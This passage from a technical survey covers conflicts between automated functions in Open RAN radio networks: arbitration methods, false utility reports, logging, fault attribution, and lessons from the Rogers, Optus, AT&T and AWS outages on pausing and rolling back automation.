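Squaring a utility is equivalent to counting that function twice in the product, so the false report gives the coverage function double weight without the operator's approval. If the energy-saving function's utility is squared too, the setting returns to 0.577. A vendor that expects its competitors to exaggerate therefore has a reason to do the same, because otherwise its function will have less influence over the setting.

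Banerjee and colleagues tested false reports in a simulated 5G network with five cells. Wadud and colleagues report that one function's false utilities cut overall performance by as much as 10%. The proposed remedy, CoDeRa, adds a controlled amount of randomness to the controller's decisions, which makes the effect of a false report harder to predict. However, the controller may then miss the best setting even when every report is accurate. CoDeRa also cannot correct measurements that a function has falsified.

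Economists have designed mechanisms that make honesty the best strategy by charging each participant for the loss it causes the others. The survey found no study that applies such a mechanism to conflicts in radio networks. The functions usually have no money to pay with, and their utilities depend on uncertain KPIs. An operator can avoid much of the problem of dishonest reporting by calculating the utilities itself from measurements that the functions cannot alter.

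#### Reputation in TACIT

In TACIT, by Armstrong and colleagues, rApps vote on proposed changes without a central arbiter. Each rApp predicts how a change would affect its KPIs, then votes. The system combines the votes as a product of utilities and gives more weight to rApps with better reputations. It updates these reputations by observing what happens after each decision. Wadud and colleagues report that this limited the influence of a failing rApp in a simulation with 19 cells and seven rApps.

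Reputation works best when functions make many similar decisions, because a false prediction soon counts against the function that made it. It offers less protection against a function that is accurate on ordinary days and wrong during a rare event. New functions have no record, so the operator has to choose a starting weight for them. When several functions act at once, an update may also lower one function's reputation for a poor result that another caused.

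### Learned arbitration

ACCoRD learns by trial and error how to respond to each conflict. One neural network chooses a response and another estimates how good the result will be. ACCoRD can let a request through, adjust it in small steps, or reject it and make the function wait before sending another request. Wadud and colleagues report that, at medium and high load, it had the lowest penalty score of the methods compared. They tested it only in simulation, and only on indirect conflicts between load balancing and handover optimisation.

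Such a system could help when the same conflict keeps recurring and engineers cannot write a good rule for it. It needs a realistic simulator, because learning by trial and error on a live network would expose customers to its bad decisions. The survey found no general guarantee that these systems reach a stable policy when the functions around them are also learning. Operators also have to retest the arbiter whenever they add a function.

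Another option is to learn only to predict outcomes and use a formula to choose actions. Kurtulan and colleagues' system intercepts a group of requests, predicts the result of running each subset over the next five seconds, then chooses the subset with the highest utility and blocks the remaining requests for five seconds. An engineer can check those predictions against what happened. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional request, so ten simultaneous requests produce 1,024 subsets.

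All these methods choose between requests. They do not guarantee that the loops will be stable together afterwards, which requires a separate check.

### When not to intervene

Arbitration has costs of its own, including extra messages, delay and disruption to functions that were working well. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, propose comparing these costs with the expected benefit before acting. For each possible remedy, their software calculates:

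net utility = share of loss prevented × expected loss − uncertainty penalty − cost

The controller intervenes if the best remedy scores above 0.18 and the uncertainty is not too high. It tolerates the conflict if the score is below −0.02. Otherwise it defers the decision and observes the network again. After two deferrals it has to intervene.

Suppose QACM would prevent 88% of the loss from a direct conflict, with an uncertainty penalty of 0.02 and a cost of 0.05. If the expected loss is 0.30, the net utility is 0.194 and the controller intervenes. If the loss is 0.20, the net utility is 0.106 and the controller waits. If the loss is 0.04, the net utility is −0.035 and the controller leaves the conflict alone.

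In 30 simulations with four xApps for handovers, load balancing, coverage and energy saving, the controller on average deferred 66.8% of conflict episodes, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. Its net utility per intervention was 3.9 times that of a rule that always intervened.

| Rule | Interventions per run | Net utility per intervention | Net utility per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
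| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene if net utility is above zero | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

Net utility, in the last column, is the better measure for an operator because it includes the cost of intervening. By that measure, the proposed triage did worse than always intervening, and the simplest cost-benefit rule did best. The triage thresholds were too cautious for the costs in the model.

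The controller made 47.6% of its interventions only because it had reached its limit of two deferrals. It reached that limit after 20 milliseconds, which gives most network problems little time to clear up. The episodes it tolerated had the highest uncertainty, because the uncertainty penalty lowers the score of every remedy. The controller could therefore tolerate a serious conflict because its data were poor. The researchers took the utilities from their own model and did not apply the decisions to the simulated network to see their effects.

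Their follow-up, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, did apply them, in a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices. The controller protects a minimum signal strength of −95 dBm. Its predictions are within 3.36 dB of the true value about 95% of the time. If the predicted signal is −91.64 dBm or stronger, the true signal would still meet the minimum even with an error of that size, so the controller tolerates the conflict. If the prediction is below −98.36 dBm, the controller intervenes. Between those values, it withholds the power cut and waits up to two half-second control cycles for another measurement.

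| Rule | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Decisions with signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always has priority | 76.8 | 78.5% |
| Confidence-aware triage | 80.2 | 58.2% |

The method's 30% reduction in interventions comes from a single selected run, in which it intervened in 280 conflicts, compared with 400 under fixed priority. In another 101 conflicts, it withheld the energy-saving request while it waited. Including those, it changed the functions' requests in 381 cases, only about 5% fewer than fixed priority did. Surprisingly, signals were also stronger than under fixed priority, even though fixed priority always overrode the energy-saving request. The experiment does not isolate the reason.

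The two studies support waiting when a conflict may end without intervention and the delay would do little harm. They do not establish what share of conflicts an operator can generally ignore, since the first controller intervened in a fifth of episodes and the second in 70%.

### When the arbiter fails

#### Delay and outages

An arbiter for xApps may have only 10 milliseconds to answer. Suppose 100 xApps each send ten requests a second, and the arbiter handles them one at a time. If each request takes half a millisecond, the arbiter is busy half the time. If each takes 2 milliseconds, it receives two seconds of work every second, and its queue grows until its decisions come too late to be useful. A request should therefore expire if the arbiter cannot answer in time. Slower methods are better suited to slower functions such as rApps. One ledger-based arbiter for rApps in the survey by Wadud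 and colleagues took an average of 15.4 seconds per decision.

A central arbiter is also a single point of failure. If it stops, the platform can let every request through, which brings back the original conflicts, or block them all, which freezes the network's settings. Freezing cell B's offset at −1.6 dB for an hour would do little harm, but freezing the division of capacity between slices could cut off a service when demand shifts. The operator should choose a fallback for each parameter in advance and test it by switching the arbiter off.

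A backup arbiter helps only if it has the current list of decisions and the main arbiter has definitely stopped. Otherwise, the two might issue conflicting instructions.

#### Unsafe order

The same actions can be safe in one order and harmful in another. Before an energy-saving function switches off a carrier, the load balancer has to move the phones using it. If the two commands travel through different interfaces, the switch-off command may arrive first and disconnect those phones.

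Hou and Yang, whose work Wadud and colleagues describe, check a whole plan before any of it runs. Their method represents the actions as a graph showing which must finish before others start, and allows for a maximum delay in each action. Across 144 plans, 87% to 89% of the action pairs needed no fixed order, so most actions could run in parallel. The guaranteed maximum completion time was about a tenth of that for running the actions one at a time.

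#### Bypass routes

An arbiter can settle only the requests that pass through it. Sultana and colleagues' interceptor covers control messages from xApps, so it would not stop an rApp, an engineer's script or a feature inside the base station from changing the same setting by another route. The arbiter's record would then show −1.6 dB while the base station used −3 dB.

The strongest protection is to let only the arbiter's account write to shared parameters. Engineers still need a way to change them in an emergency, and the arbiter should receive a notice whenever they do. The operator may be unable to intercept changes made by features inside the equipment, but it can restrict those features' range or switch them off.

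#### Attacks on coordination

Loops that coordinate have to exchange goals, plans and measurements, which gives attackers more to steal or alter. ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (ZSM 017, 2026) covers the threats at each step of coordination between superior and subordinate loops.

| Step | Threat | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | An attacker changes a goal or sends a false fault report | Loops use up capacity on a problem that does not exist |
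| Finding interactions | An attacker alters measurements, logs or configuration files | Loops respond to false conditions |
| Comparing plans | An attacker poses as the superior loop | The attacker obtains the subordinate loops' plans |
| Enabling and pausing actions | An attacker alters a pause or resume message | Loops carry out the wrong operation |
| Coordinating simultaneous actions | An attacker alters shared data or steals credentials | Loops make bad decisions, or the attacker acts as a trusted loop |

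Loops of equal rank are also vulnerable because an attack on one can spread to another, and neither is responsible for the other's security. An attacker could also alter intents so that they conflict, which would make the network's own functions cause the damage.

ETSI proposes countermeasures that include encryption, strict access control, protection against altered data, and stronger identity checks. It also proposes giving each loop a trust level based on evidence such as its performance, security logs and behaviour. A superior loop would then use the current trust levels to choose which subordinate loops to work with. This is difficult across different parts of a network because each part measures trust differently.

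ZSM 017 lists no threats to the last step of coordination, in which loops report how an action affected them. A false report could have much the same effect as a false utility in bargaining. For example, a compromised energy-saving function could falsely report that a competing function had lowered performance, and so get that function's action reversed. The coordinator should check such reports against the operator's own measurements before it penalises a function.

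## Watching the combined behaviour and tracing faults to a function

An arbiter chooses a setting by predicting its effects, and the prediction can be wrong. In cell B, the platform chose a handover offset of −1.6 dB because it predicted that 1.9% of handovers would fail at that setting. If 2.3% fail, engineers need a record of what every function did to find out whether the offset, another function or a change in traffic is responsible.

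### What to log

The record of LB-07's request at 17:15 might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What an engineer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | LB-07 asks to move cell B's offset from −1 to −3 dB at 17:15:00 | Who wanted what, and when |
| Reason | Load is 90%; the target is below 80% | Which measurement prompted the request |
| Decision | Reduced to −1.6 dB, because HR-03 has priority and its failure limit is 2% | Which rule settled the conflict |
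| Value applied | −1.6 dB, read back from the base station at 17:15:02 | Whether the change went through |
| Expected effect | Load 86%, handover failures 1.9% | What the platform predicted |
| Measured effect | Load 86%, handover failures 2.3% at 17:35 | Whether the prediction was right |

The expected effect is easy to leave out, but without it, a reader can see only that 2.3% is slightly above target. Comparing 2.3% with the predicted 1.9% shows that the platform may be underestimating failures in cell B, in which case its next compromise will also be wrong.

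Research systems already record parts of this. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* describes each decision by its xApp, cell, parameter, requested change and time, but does not include the reason for it. The arbiter in *xTRUCE* (2026) adds a reason by issuing a machine-readable certificate that lists the targets it relaxed and the limits that constrained the result. If the calculation runs out of time, the certificate records that there is no new result, but the arbiter still sends a safe action to the network. The log should mark such actions as fallbacks, or an engineer may mistake them for calculated results.

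Logging rApps is harder because their actions leave the controller through several interfaces. *rApp Observability* (Riggio, 2026) describes a read-only logger that collects actions from the R1, A1 and O1 interfaces, with the old and new value of each parameter. O1 carries configuration changes directly to the equipment. A policy sent over A1 takes effect only when an xApp acts on it, so the log should attach the policy's identifier to every resulting command.

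All the entries need a common clock. If a base station's clock runs 20 seconds slow, a rise in failures that happens at 17:15:10 will be logged at 17:14:50, before the change that caused it. Software that looks for causes among earlier actions would then rule out that change. Riggio's logger avoids this by timestamping measurements and actions from the same time source.

Functions that act more often produce more records. An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds produces 864,000 records a day in a single cell. An operator could keep hourly summaries and save the full records only for the minutes around a KPI breach.

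A fault can also begin outside the radio network, for example when a cloud platform moves a core network program to an overloaded server. Linux Foundation Networking's *Applied Observability for AIOps*, a page by an open-source working group of operators and vendors, reports that no standardised, production-proven practice exists for monitoring a telecom network end to end. An operator that wants one log across radio, transport, core and cloud will have to design much of it itself.

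### Signs that functions are working against each other

Four patterns in the log deserve an engineer's attention. The thresholds below are illustrative, and an operator would set its own from past data.

| Sign | Test | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter keeps reversing | In one hour, its total movement is at least four times its net change, and more than one function moved it | Demand that rises and falls quickly |
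| A function repeats rejected requests | The platform refuses or reduces the same request three cycles in a row | A short overload that will pass |
| A KPI worsens while every function reports success | A KPI that no function controls is outside its usual range for three readings, while all functions in the area report that they met their targets | A fault in a new phone model |
| Many functions act at once after one event | The number of functions changing settings in neighbouring cells within five minutes is far above normal | A site failure that the neighbours have to cover |

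Before arbitration, cell B's offset would clearly fail the first test, because eight changes of 2 dB add up to 16 dB of movement in an hour with no net change. An engineer should still check the service figures before intervening, since a conflict over a setting may do little harm.

Arbitration can prevent that test from detecting a conflict. Once the platform holds the offset at −1.6 dB, the reversals stop, but load stays at 86% and LB-07 keeps requesting −3 dB. The rejected requests show that LB-07 cannot meet its target. Blocking them would remove the warning without reducing the cell's load, so the operator should review the target or the priority.

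The third test needs at least one measurement that does not belong to any function, such as dropped calls. It is also slow, because three bad readings take 45 minutes to arrive when readings come every 15 minutes. The monitor in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* logs every KPI breach and immediately triggers a check for conflicts, which is faster but would produce more false alarms on noisy measurements.

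False alarms are a particular problem for the fourth test. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an operator watching 200 groups of cells makes 57,600 checks a day. Flagging the busiest 1% of periods would produce 576 alarms a day, while flagging the busiest 0.01% would produce about six. The trend over the following cycles is a better clue. After a site failure, neighbouring functions should make many changes in the first cycle and fewer in each later one. If the changes stay as frequent or get larger, the functions are probably responding to one another.

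### Tracing a change to an action

The simplest rule is to blame a fault on the most recent change. Advertisers use a similar rule, "last-click attribution", which credits a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Blaming the latest change works when changes are rare, but in a cell where they are frequent, that change may have nothing to do with the problem.

Riggio combines the timing of each action with two other kinds of evidence.

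1. **Detect the change.** Software scans every KPI in every cell for a lasting shift. It does this by dividing the measurements into stretches with different statistics. More divisions always fit the data better, so each one carries a penalty, and the software keeps only those that improve the fit by more than the penalty. It first adjusts each reading for the average and spread of the previous five minutes, so that a gradual rise in evening traffic does not count as a shift.
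2. **List the suspects.** The software finds every action in the previous 60 seconds that targeted the cell. It discards a shift that has no suspects. If there is only one, that action gets a full confidence score of 1.
3. **Test whether the function's actions usually precede such changes.** This is a Granger test. It compares two forecasts of the KPI, one from the KPI's own history and one that also uses the times of the function's actions, while allowing for the other functions' actions. The score *g* is 1 minus the test's p-value.
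4. **Compare affected with unaffected cells.** The software measures how much the KPI moved in the 30 seconds after the action, compared with the 30 seconds before, and subtracts the movement in a similar neighbouring cell. It divides the result by the KPI's normal variation to get a score *e*, capped at 1.
5. **Rank the suspects.** A third score, *d*, falls with the time between the action and the shift, and the final score is the average of *g*, *e* and *d*. If the top two are less than 0.1 apart, the software reports shared responsibility.

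For an illustration, take a load balancer that acted 10 seconds before a shift and an energy-saving function that acted 30 seconds before it:

| Score | Load balancer | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence, *g* | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Comparison, *e* | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Timing, *d* | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The gap is 0.08, so the software attributes the fault to both functions. If the energy-saving function had acted 10 seconds earlier, with its other scores unchanged, its average would fall to 0.68 and the software would attribute the fault to the load balancer alone. An engineer should therefore look at the separate scores, especially because the energy-saving function has the stronger result in the comparison.

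The scores are not probabilities. A function with no effect on a KPI gets an average *g* of about 0.5, because its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because *e* is capped, an effect equal to the KPI's normal variation scores the same as one ten times as large.

#### What the simulation showed

Riggio ran open-source controller software with a simulated network of 21 cells and 200 phones. Three rApps handled load balancing, energy saving and handovers, and took 60 actions in each hour-long run. When actions were at least 90 seconds apart, the method identified the correct rApp for 97% of the shifts. When actions overlapped in time but targeted different cells, accuracy was 94%. Some errors occurred because traffic moved to a neighbouring cell after the energy-saving rApp switched off a carrier.

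Accuracy fell to 71% when rApps acted on the same cells as little as five seconds apart. Ranking by timing alone, which selects the rApp that acted last, was correct 52% of the time. The correct rApp was among the top two candidates in 91% of cases, but choosing two of the three rApps at random would include it two-thirds of the time. The software reported shared responsibility for 24% of events, and the candidates it listed included the true cause in 89% of those.

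Shortening the 60-second search window to 5 seconds reduced accuracy to 48% because many effects had not appeared yet. Windows longer than 90 seconds included more unrelated actions.

An operator may not have data this detailed. The simulation produced KPI readings every second, while *Causal Intervention Sequence Analysis for Fault Tracking in Radio Access Networks* (2025) notes that early diagnostic tools relied on 15-minute averages. At the simulation's rate of 60 actions an hour, about 15 would fall between two such readings, and a 60-second window would be useless.

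Riggio leaves chains of actions to future work. In cell B, the method could correctly identify HR-03's change as the immediate cause of the congestion, but an engineer would need the logged reason to see that HR-03 was reacting to LB-07.

#### Two meanings of shared responsibility

In Riggio's experiment, each shift had at most one responsible rApp, so a result shared between rApps meant the software could not tell which one was responsible. Two functions can also cause a problem together. If one lowers a cell's transmit power while another moves phones into that cell, calls may drop only because both acted.

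Assigning half the blame to each would be arbitrary in that case. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026), which uses smoking and asbestos as an example, explains that the right division depends on how the causes combine, which is not directly observed. An operator's report should therefore distinguish "one of these two, unknown which" from "both together". In the first case the operator needs more evidence, while in the second, changing either function might solve the problem.

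### Comparing affected cells with unaffected ones

Suppose dropped calls rise from 0.8% to 1.4% in cells where a load balancer acted, and from 0.8% to 1.1% in similar cells where it did not. The same subtraction that an operator uses to judge a staged release gives the load balancer's share:

(1.4 − 0.8) − (1.1 − 0.8) = 0.3 percentage points

The other 0.3 points come from something that affected both groups, such as evening traffic. This holds only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the load balancer's action. That assumption can fail in several ways.

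One source of error is that the action can also affect the comparison cells. If the load balancer pushed phones into them and caused 0.2 points of their rise, the background rise was only 0.1 and the true effect is 0.5. Riggio's method is vulnerable to this error because its comparison cells are immediate neighbours. More distant cells would avoid the problem but may have different traffic and weather.

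A local event can also explain a rise. If the load balancer acted around a stadium, and a match alone would have added the same 0.3 points there, the load balancer caused none of the rise. The risk of blaming it wrongly is common because a load balancer acts where load is already growing.

A second function may have acted in the same cells at the same time, in which case the 0.3 points are the combined effect of both.

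Engineers can check the assumption against data from earlier days. If the gap between the two groups' changes stayed within 0.1 points on the previous ten evenings, a gap of 0.3 stands out. If it often reached 0.4, a gap of 0.3 shows very little.

The test also needs many calls. With 10,000 calls in each group before and after the change, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, which is larger than the effect. With 100,000 calls, it falls to about 0.12. A 30-second window in one cell contains far too few calls, so for rare events the operator has to combine many cells or wait longer.

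### Explanations, counterfactuals and a ledger

Some researchers look for evidence of a conflict in a function's decisions. *XAI4C*, by Varshney, Mungari and colleagues, uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. The software changes one input at a time, such as latency or the number of available resource blocks, and records how the output changes. When a KPI gets worse, it compares the inputs' contributions with those from a stable period. A classifier then labels the cause as either a conflict or something external.

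They tested this in simulation on an xApp that divides capacity between slices. In one case, an energy-saving xApp reduced the resource blocks available to the slicing xApp. In the other, another xApp also limited how much data each block could carry. To simulate the external cause, the researchers made the radio signal 20% more variable. Detection accuracy was 13.6% better than PACIFISTA's in the first case and 30% better in the second, and the method needed 10 samples instead of 17. The paper doesn't give the underlying accuracy figures. PACIFISTA is also an awkward benchmark because it is mainly meant to screen functions before release.

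The classifier separates conflicts from external causes, but it does not identify the responsible function. In the second case, both added xApps were active, and Varshney and colleagues did not try to tell them apart or test a correction. According to Wadud and colleagues, a follow-up by the same group evaluated corrective parameter changes, again in simulation. An operator would also need vendors' permission to run these tests on their models.

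*Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) uses explainable machine learning to find parameters, such as bandwidth and transmit power, that jointly affect a KPI. It then estimates how much a given change in each parameter would affect the KPI. An operator could use these estimates to decide how much conflict to tolerate.

A more direct approach is to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what the KPI would have been if a different application had been in control. Hou and colleagues, whose work Wadud and colleagues describe, do this from logged data using a conformal method, which gives a range designed to contain the true value a chosen share of the time. If dropped calls are at 1.4% and the estimated range without the load balancer is 0.9% to 1.2%, the load balancer is a plausible cause. A range of 0.9% to 1.6% would be inconclusive because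 it includes 1.4%. Hou and colleagues did not show that their method can detect implicit conflicts, or that a network with several active applications recovers after a correction.

Even a good estimate will not settle a dispute between vendors who distrust the log behind it. ORACLE, the ledger-based arbiter by Armstrong and colleagues from the survey, averaged 15.4 seconds per decision. It stores rApps' proposals and their predicted effects on a ledger shared among approved participants. Programs on the ledger apply a published decision rule and link each decision to the measured outcome. A prototype with four validating computers processed 932 decisions from 257 simulated conflict scenarios.

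ORACLE's main value is that a vendor could not quietly rewrite a bad prediction. It does not detect conflicts or guarantee that the predictions it stores are accurate. An operator that only needs an internal record could get much of the same protection from an ordinary log that functions can add to but not edit.

### The missing test of an implicit conflict

The main gap in the evidence concerns implicit conflicts. Wadud and colleagues found no study that detected, diagnosed and corrected one on a physical controller and then verified recovery, so no one has measured how often the whole process succeeds.

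A convincing test is difficult to arrange because researchers have to create a harmful link that the software has no information about, while traffic and radio conditions vary enough to provide other possible explanations. Wadud and colleagues propose measuring how often the software identifies the wrong cause, how many unnecessary interventions it makes, how long recovery takes, and whether the affected KPI recovers.

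Operators can run a small trial when they suspect a function. If dropped calls have risen to 1.4% in 40 cells, engineers can pause the load balancer in 20 of them, chosen at random, and restore the old offsets there. If the rate fell to 1.1% in those 20 cells and didn't change in the rest, that would be much stronger evidence that the load balancer contributed than any ranking from the log. The trial would also show whether the correction works. If two functions caused the harm together, undoing either one might lower the rate, so engineers should repeat the trial with the other function before deciding which one to restrict.

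## Stopping and reversing automated functions in an outage

Pausing a load balancer in 20 cells is a small, planned trial, but in an outage engineers may have to stop many functions before they know which one is at fault, and they may have no working connection to the equipment. Detailed accounts of four large outages show how far automation contributed to each and what slowed recovery.

| Outage | Duration | Scale | Did interacting functions cause it? |
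|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | About 26 hours | More than 12 million customers | No |
| Optus, Australia, November 2023 | About 12 hours | 10.2 million subscribers | No; many routers reacted separately to the same data |
| AT&T, United States, February 2024 | At least 12 hours | More than 125 million devices | No |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours | Users of its Northern Virginia region | Yes |

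### What automation did in each outage

#### Rogers: a risk rating that fell with each success

Rogers ran its mobile, home internet and phone services over one shared core of routers. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed this core, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian regulator. The filter had limited the number of routes, or paths to other networks, that those routers passed on. Without it, the core routers received more routes than their memory could hold. By 4:58 the core could no longer carry traffic.

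Rogers's risk-rating algorithm had contributed earlier. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but the algorithm rated this change as low risk because earlier phases had succeeded. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or seek senior approval. The earlier successes were poor evidence that removing this filter would be safe.

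The other causes were human error and design. Staff deleted the filter to tidy up the configuration, and the audits missed the mistake. Rogers had also set no limit on the number of routes a core router would accept, and Xona Partners concluded that such a limit could have prevented the failure.

#### Optus: 90 routers with the same kind of limit

Unlike Rogers's routers, Optus's were set to disconnect themselves when they exceeded preset limits. According to *The Optus network outage*, an Australian Senate committee's account, a scheduled upgrade at an internet exchange run by Singtel, Optus's parent company, triggered the outage. Traffic moved to another link with a different configuration, and many route changes spread through the network. At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, almost 90 routers exceeded their limits and disconnected.

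iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reports that the limits were default settings. Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told the committee that her team had not known about this failsafe. It worked as configured on each router, but nobody had planned for it to trigger on all of them at once.

The routers were responding to the same data, not to one another, so this was not a conflict between functions. It still matters for overseeing many functions, because a backup with the same limit as the equipment it is meant to replace can fail at the same time. Optus later reconfigured its gateway routers to stop large routing changes from spreading, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

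#### AT&T: a protective shutdown

The US Federal Communications Commission's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) describes an automated protective response that disconnected AT&T Mobility customers across the country. At 2:42 a.m., an AT&T employee added a piece of equipment with a configuration error to the live network. Equipment downstream passed the error on, and the network automatically entered "protect mode", which cut all connections to keep the fault from spreading. Customers began losing voice and 5G data service three minutes after the change. The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres.

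One employee had made the configuration error and another had loaded the change, without the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. Laboratory tests had also missed the problem. The FCC found that proper controls on the downstream equipment would have prevented the outage. Protect mode greatly widened the loss of service, but it may also have spared other systems, so the outage does not justify removing such protection.

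#### Amazon: two processes in a race

The clearest published case of two automated processes racing each other is the October 2025 outage of Amazon's cloud, though that is not a telecommunications network. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the list of network addresses for a database service. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new version of the list. Three copies of another program, the enactor, put the new versions into use, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

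1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then fell far behind while applying it.
2. The planner kept writing newer plans. A second enactor applied the newest one and started deleting very old ones.
3. The delayed enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newest plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every address listed for the service.

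Customers' software could no longer find the database. The defect had been in the program before that night, when an unlikely sequence of delays triggered it. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a talk by the Amazon engineer Craig Howard, adds that the original design was correct but that details of the program had drifted from it over time.

The same race could occur in a radio network if a request from LB-07 waited in a queue for 20 minutes and then overwrote a newer handover offset. The management platform should let old requests expire and also recheck the current setting immediately before writing a new value.

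#### Outages in 2026

The causes of several 2026 outages are less clear. Telecompaper's *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage* reports that Telstra, an Australian operator, traced a nationwide outage to a software defect in equipment that synchronises time across its network. Telstra identified the problem at about 4:30 a.m. and had fixed it by 4 p.m. In Japan, NTT Docomo's standalone 5G service, which runs on its own 5G core, failed nationwide for almost six hours on 16 November. Telecompaper's *Docomo restores third nationwide 5G SA outage in November* reports three such outages in less than two weeks.

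Resvoll (2026) reported in *Telenor har ikke funnet årsaken til alvorlig mobilfeil* that Telenor had still not found the cause of a serious mobile fault in Norway by 14 October. It would be premature to blame interacting functions for any of these outages.

### Freezing changes and choosing what to pause

The four detailed accounts suggest an order of work for engineers who suspect that automation is causing or spreading a fault:

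1. Freeze changes by people, scripts and functions in the affected area, and save the current settings and logs.
2. Pause functions that could make the fault worse, and keep protective ones running.
3. Return the network to a configuration that worked before the fault.
4. Let customers' devices reconnect in groups.
5. Restart the paused functions one at a time, checking the service after each.

The freeze on changes comes first because every new change adds another possible cause to investigate. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and its incident team identified two as possible causes of the outage. Engineers first concentrated on the core routers, although the fault came from the routers that feed them.

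Amazon stopped its address automation in every region before its engineers knew exactly how the race had happened, because the same defect could have affected any region. It finished stopping the automation nearly six hours after the outage began and had it running again in all regions eight days later. Howard explains that the company could leave it off that long because it did not urgently need the automation to add capacity. A telecommunications operator should work out in advance how long it can leave each setting unchanged. If it has already chosen fallback values in case its arbiter fails, it can use the same list.

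The table shows how an operator might treat the functions in one region during a fault. The choices are illustrative.

| Function | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent that edits routers | Pause first | It has the widest reach and can send new goals to other functions |
| Energy saving | Pause next | The network may need its spare carriers during recovery |
| Load balancer LB-07 and handover function HR-03 | Pause and hold the offset at −1.6 dB | Failed cells make load and handover figures misleading |
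| xApp that divides capacity among slices | Keep running, with fixed minimum shares | Demand can shift within seconds |
| Router overload limits and emergency-call routing | Keep running | They protect equipment and essential calls |

Engineers should stop the functions that give instructions before the functions that carry them out. If they paused LB-07 but left the agent running, the agent might detect that load was still high and try to reduce it through another function. After each pause, engineers should also check the log for new changes to see whether it has taken effect, because a function may have commands waiting in a queue.

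### Why one off switch can make things worse

A switch that stopped every automated function would also stop the ones that keep the network stable. For example, routers would no longer steer traffic around broken links, and the cloud platform would not replace failed programs. The operator would have to do this work by hand during the outage.

Amazon's engineers needed a narrower intervention. Their load balancers use health checks to take faulty servers out of service. During the recovery, new servers came into use before their network connections were ready, so the checks alternately failed and passed. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover, which also removed healthy capacity.

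At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled automatic failover but left the load balancers running. This brought the healthy servers back into service and resolved the connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after the new servers had recovered. AWS also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover.

Leaving the wrong part of a network on can also be dangerous. At least 2,697 emergency calls failed during the Optus outage, more than ten times the company's first count of 229. Optus's 4G and 5G sites automatically stopped transmitting when they lost their connection to the core network, but parts of its 3G network kept transmitting. Optus suggested that some phones stayed attached to these 3G cells, which could not connect their calls, instead of looking for another operator's network. Expert advice to a government review supported this explanation.

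Rogers had a similar problem, because its radio network kept running without a working core and many phones did not switch to another operator for emergency calls. An operator planning to shut down a core network has to decide whether its cells should keep transmitting, because a cell that transmits but cannot connect an emergency call may be worse than one that is off.

### Undoing a change without starting new ones

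Reversing an action changes the measurements that automated functions respond to. Suppose a faulty update makes an energy-saving function switch off the second carrier in any cell with a load below 50%. During a busy evening, load reaches 90% in 100 of these cells. Engineers switch the carriers back on, and load falls to 45%. If the function is still running, it will switch the carriers off again because load is below 50%.

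Load balancers in neighbouring cells can add to the problem by detecting free capacity in the repaired cells and sending phones there just before the carriers shut down. Engineers can avoid both effects by pausing the energy-saving and load-balancing functions before restoring the carriers.

When one change depends on another, undoing them in reverse order is usually safest. For example, if one function opened a new route and a second moved traffic onto it, the engineers should move the traffic back before closing the route. Restoring a complete copy of the previous night's settings is simpler, but it would erase useful changes made since then, such as a route around a cut cable.

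Some routers automatically return to their previous configuration if an engineer makes a change and doesn't confirm it within a set time. This is useful if the change cuts off the engineer's access. Rogers had not set up this feature on the routers involved, although Xona Partners could not tell whether it would have helped on the ones where the fault began.

A rollback feature can also hinder recovery. Each time Amazon's enactors installed a plan, they had to save a pointer to the previous one so that an operator could restore it. After the race, the previous plan no longer existed. According to Kazuya, the software could not handle a pointer to nothing, so it rejected every new plan and engineers had to repair the records by hand. A recovery test should therefore include a case where the saved configuration is missing or damaged.

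### Restarting in stages

AT&T removed the misconfigured equipment in about two hours, but recovery took over ten more hours. Every phone tried to register with the network again at once, and the registration systems could not keep up.

Suppose 12 million phones have lost service, and each tries to register once a minute until it succeeds. The network receives 200,000 requests a second but can complete only 5,000. If refusing a request takes a twentieth as much work as completing one, refusing all 200,000 would take twice the network's capacity, so few phones would get through.

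Now suppose the operator admits 240,000 phones at a time and keeps the others from sending requests. Each group sends 4,000 requests a second, which the system can handle, so it registers in about a minute. All 50 groups are back in about 50 minutes. In practice, the operator would need to leave a margin for failed attempts and check each group before admitting the next.

Rogers limited registrations as it restored service, a practice it had learned from an outage in April 2021. Xona Partners says this made the recovery smoother. Operators also have to choose who reconnects first. AT&T prioritized FirstNet, its network for emergency services, and restored FirstNet's infrastructure by 5 a.m., more than seven hours before registrations returned to normal for other customers.

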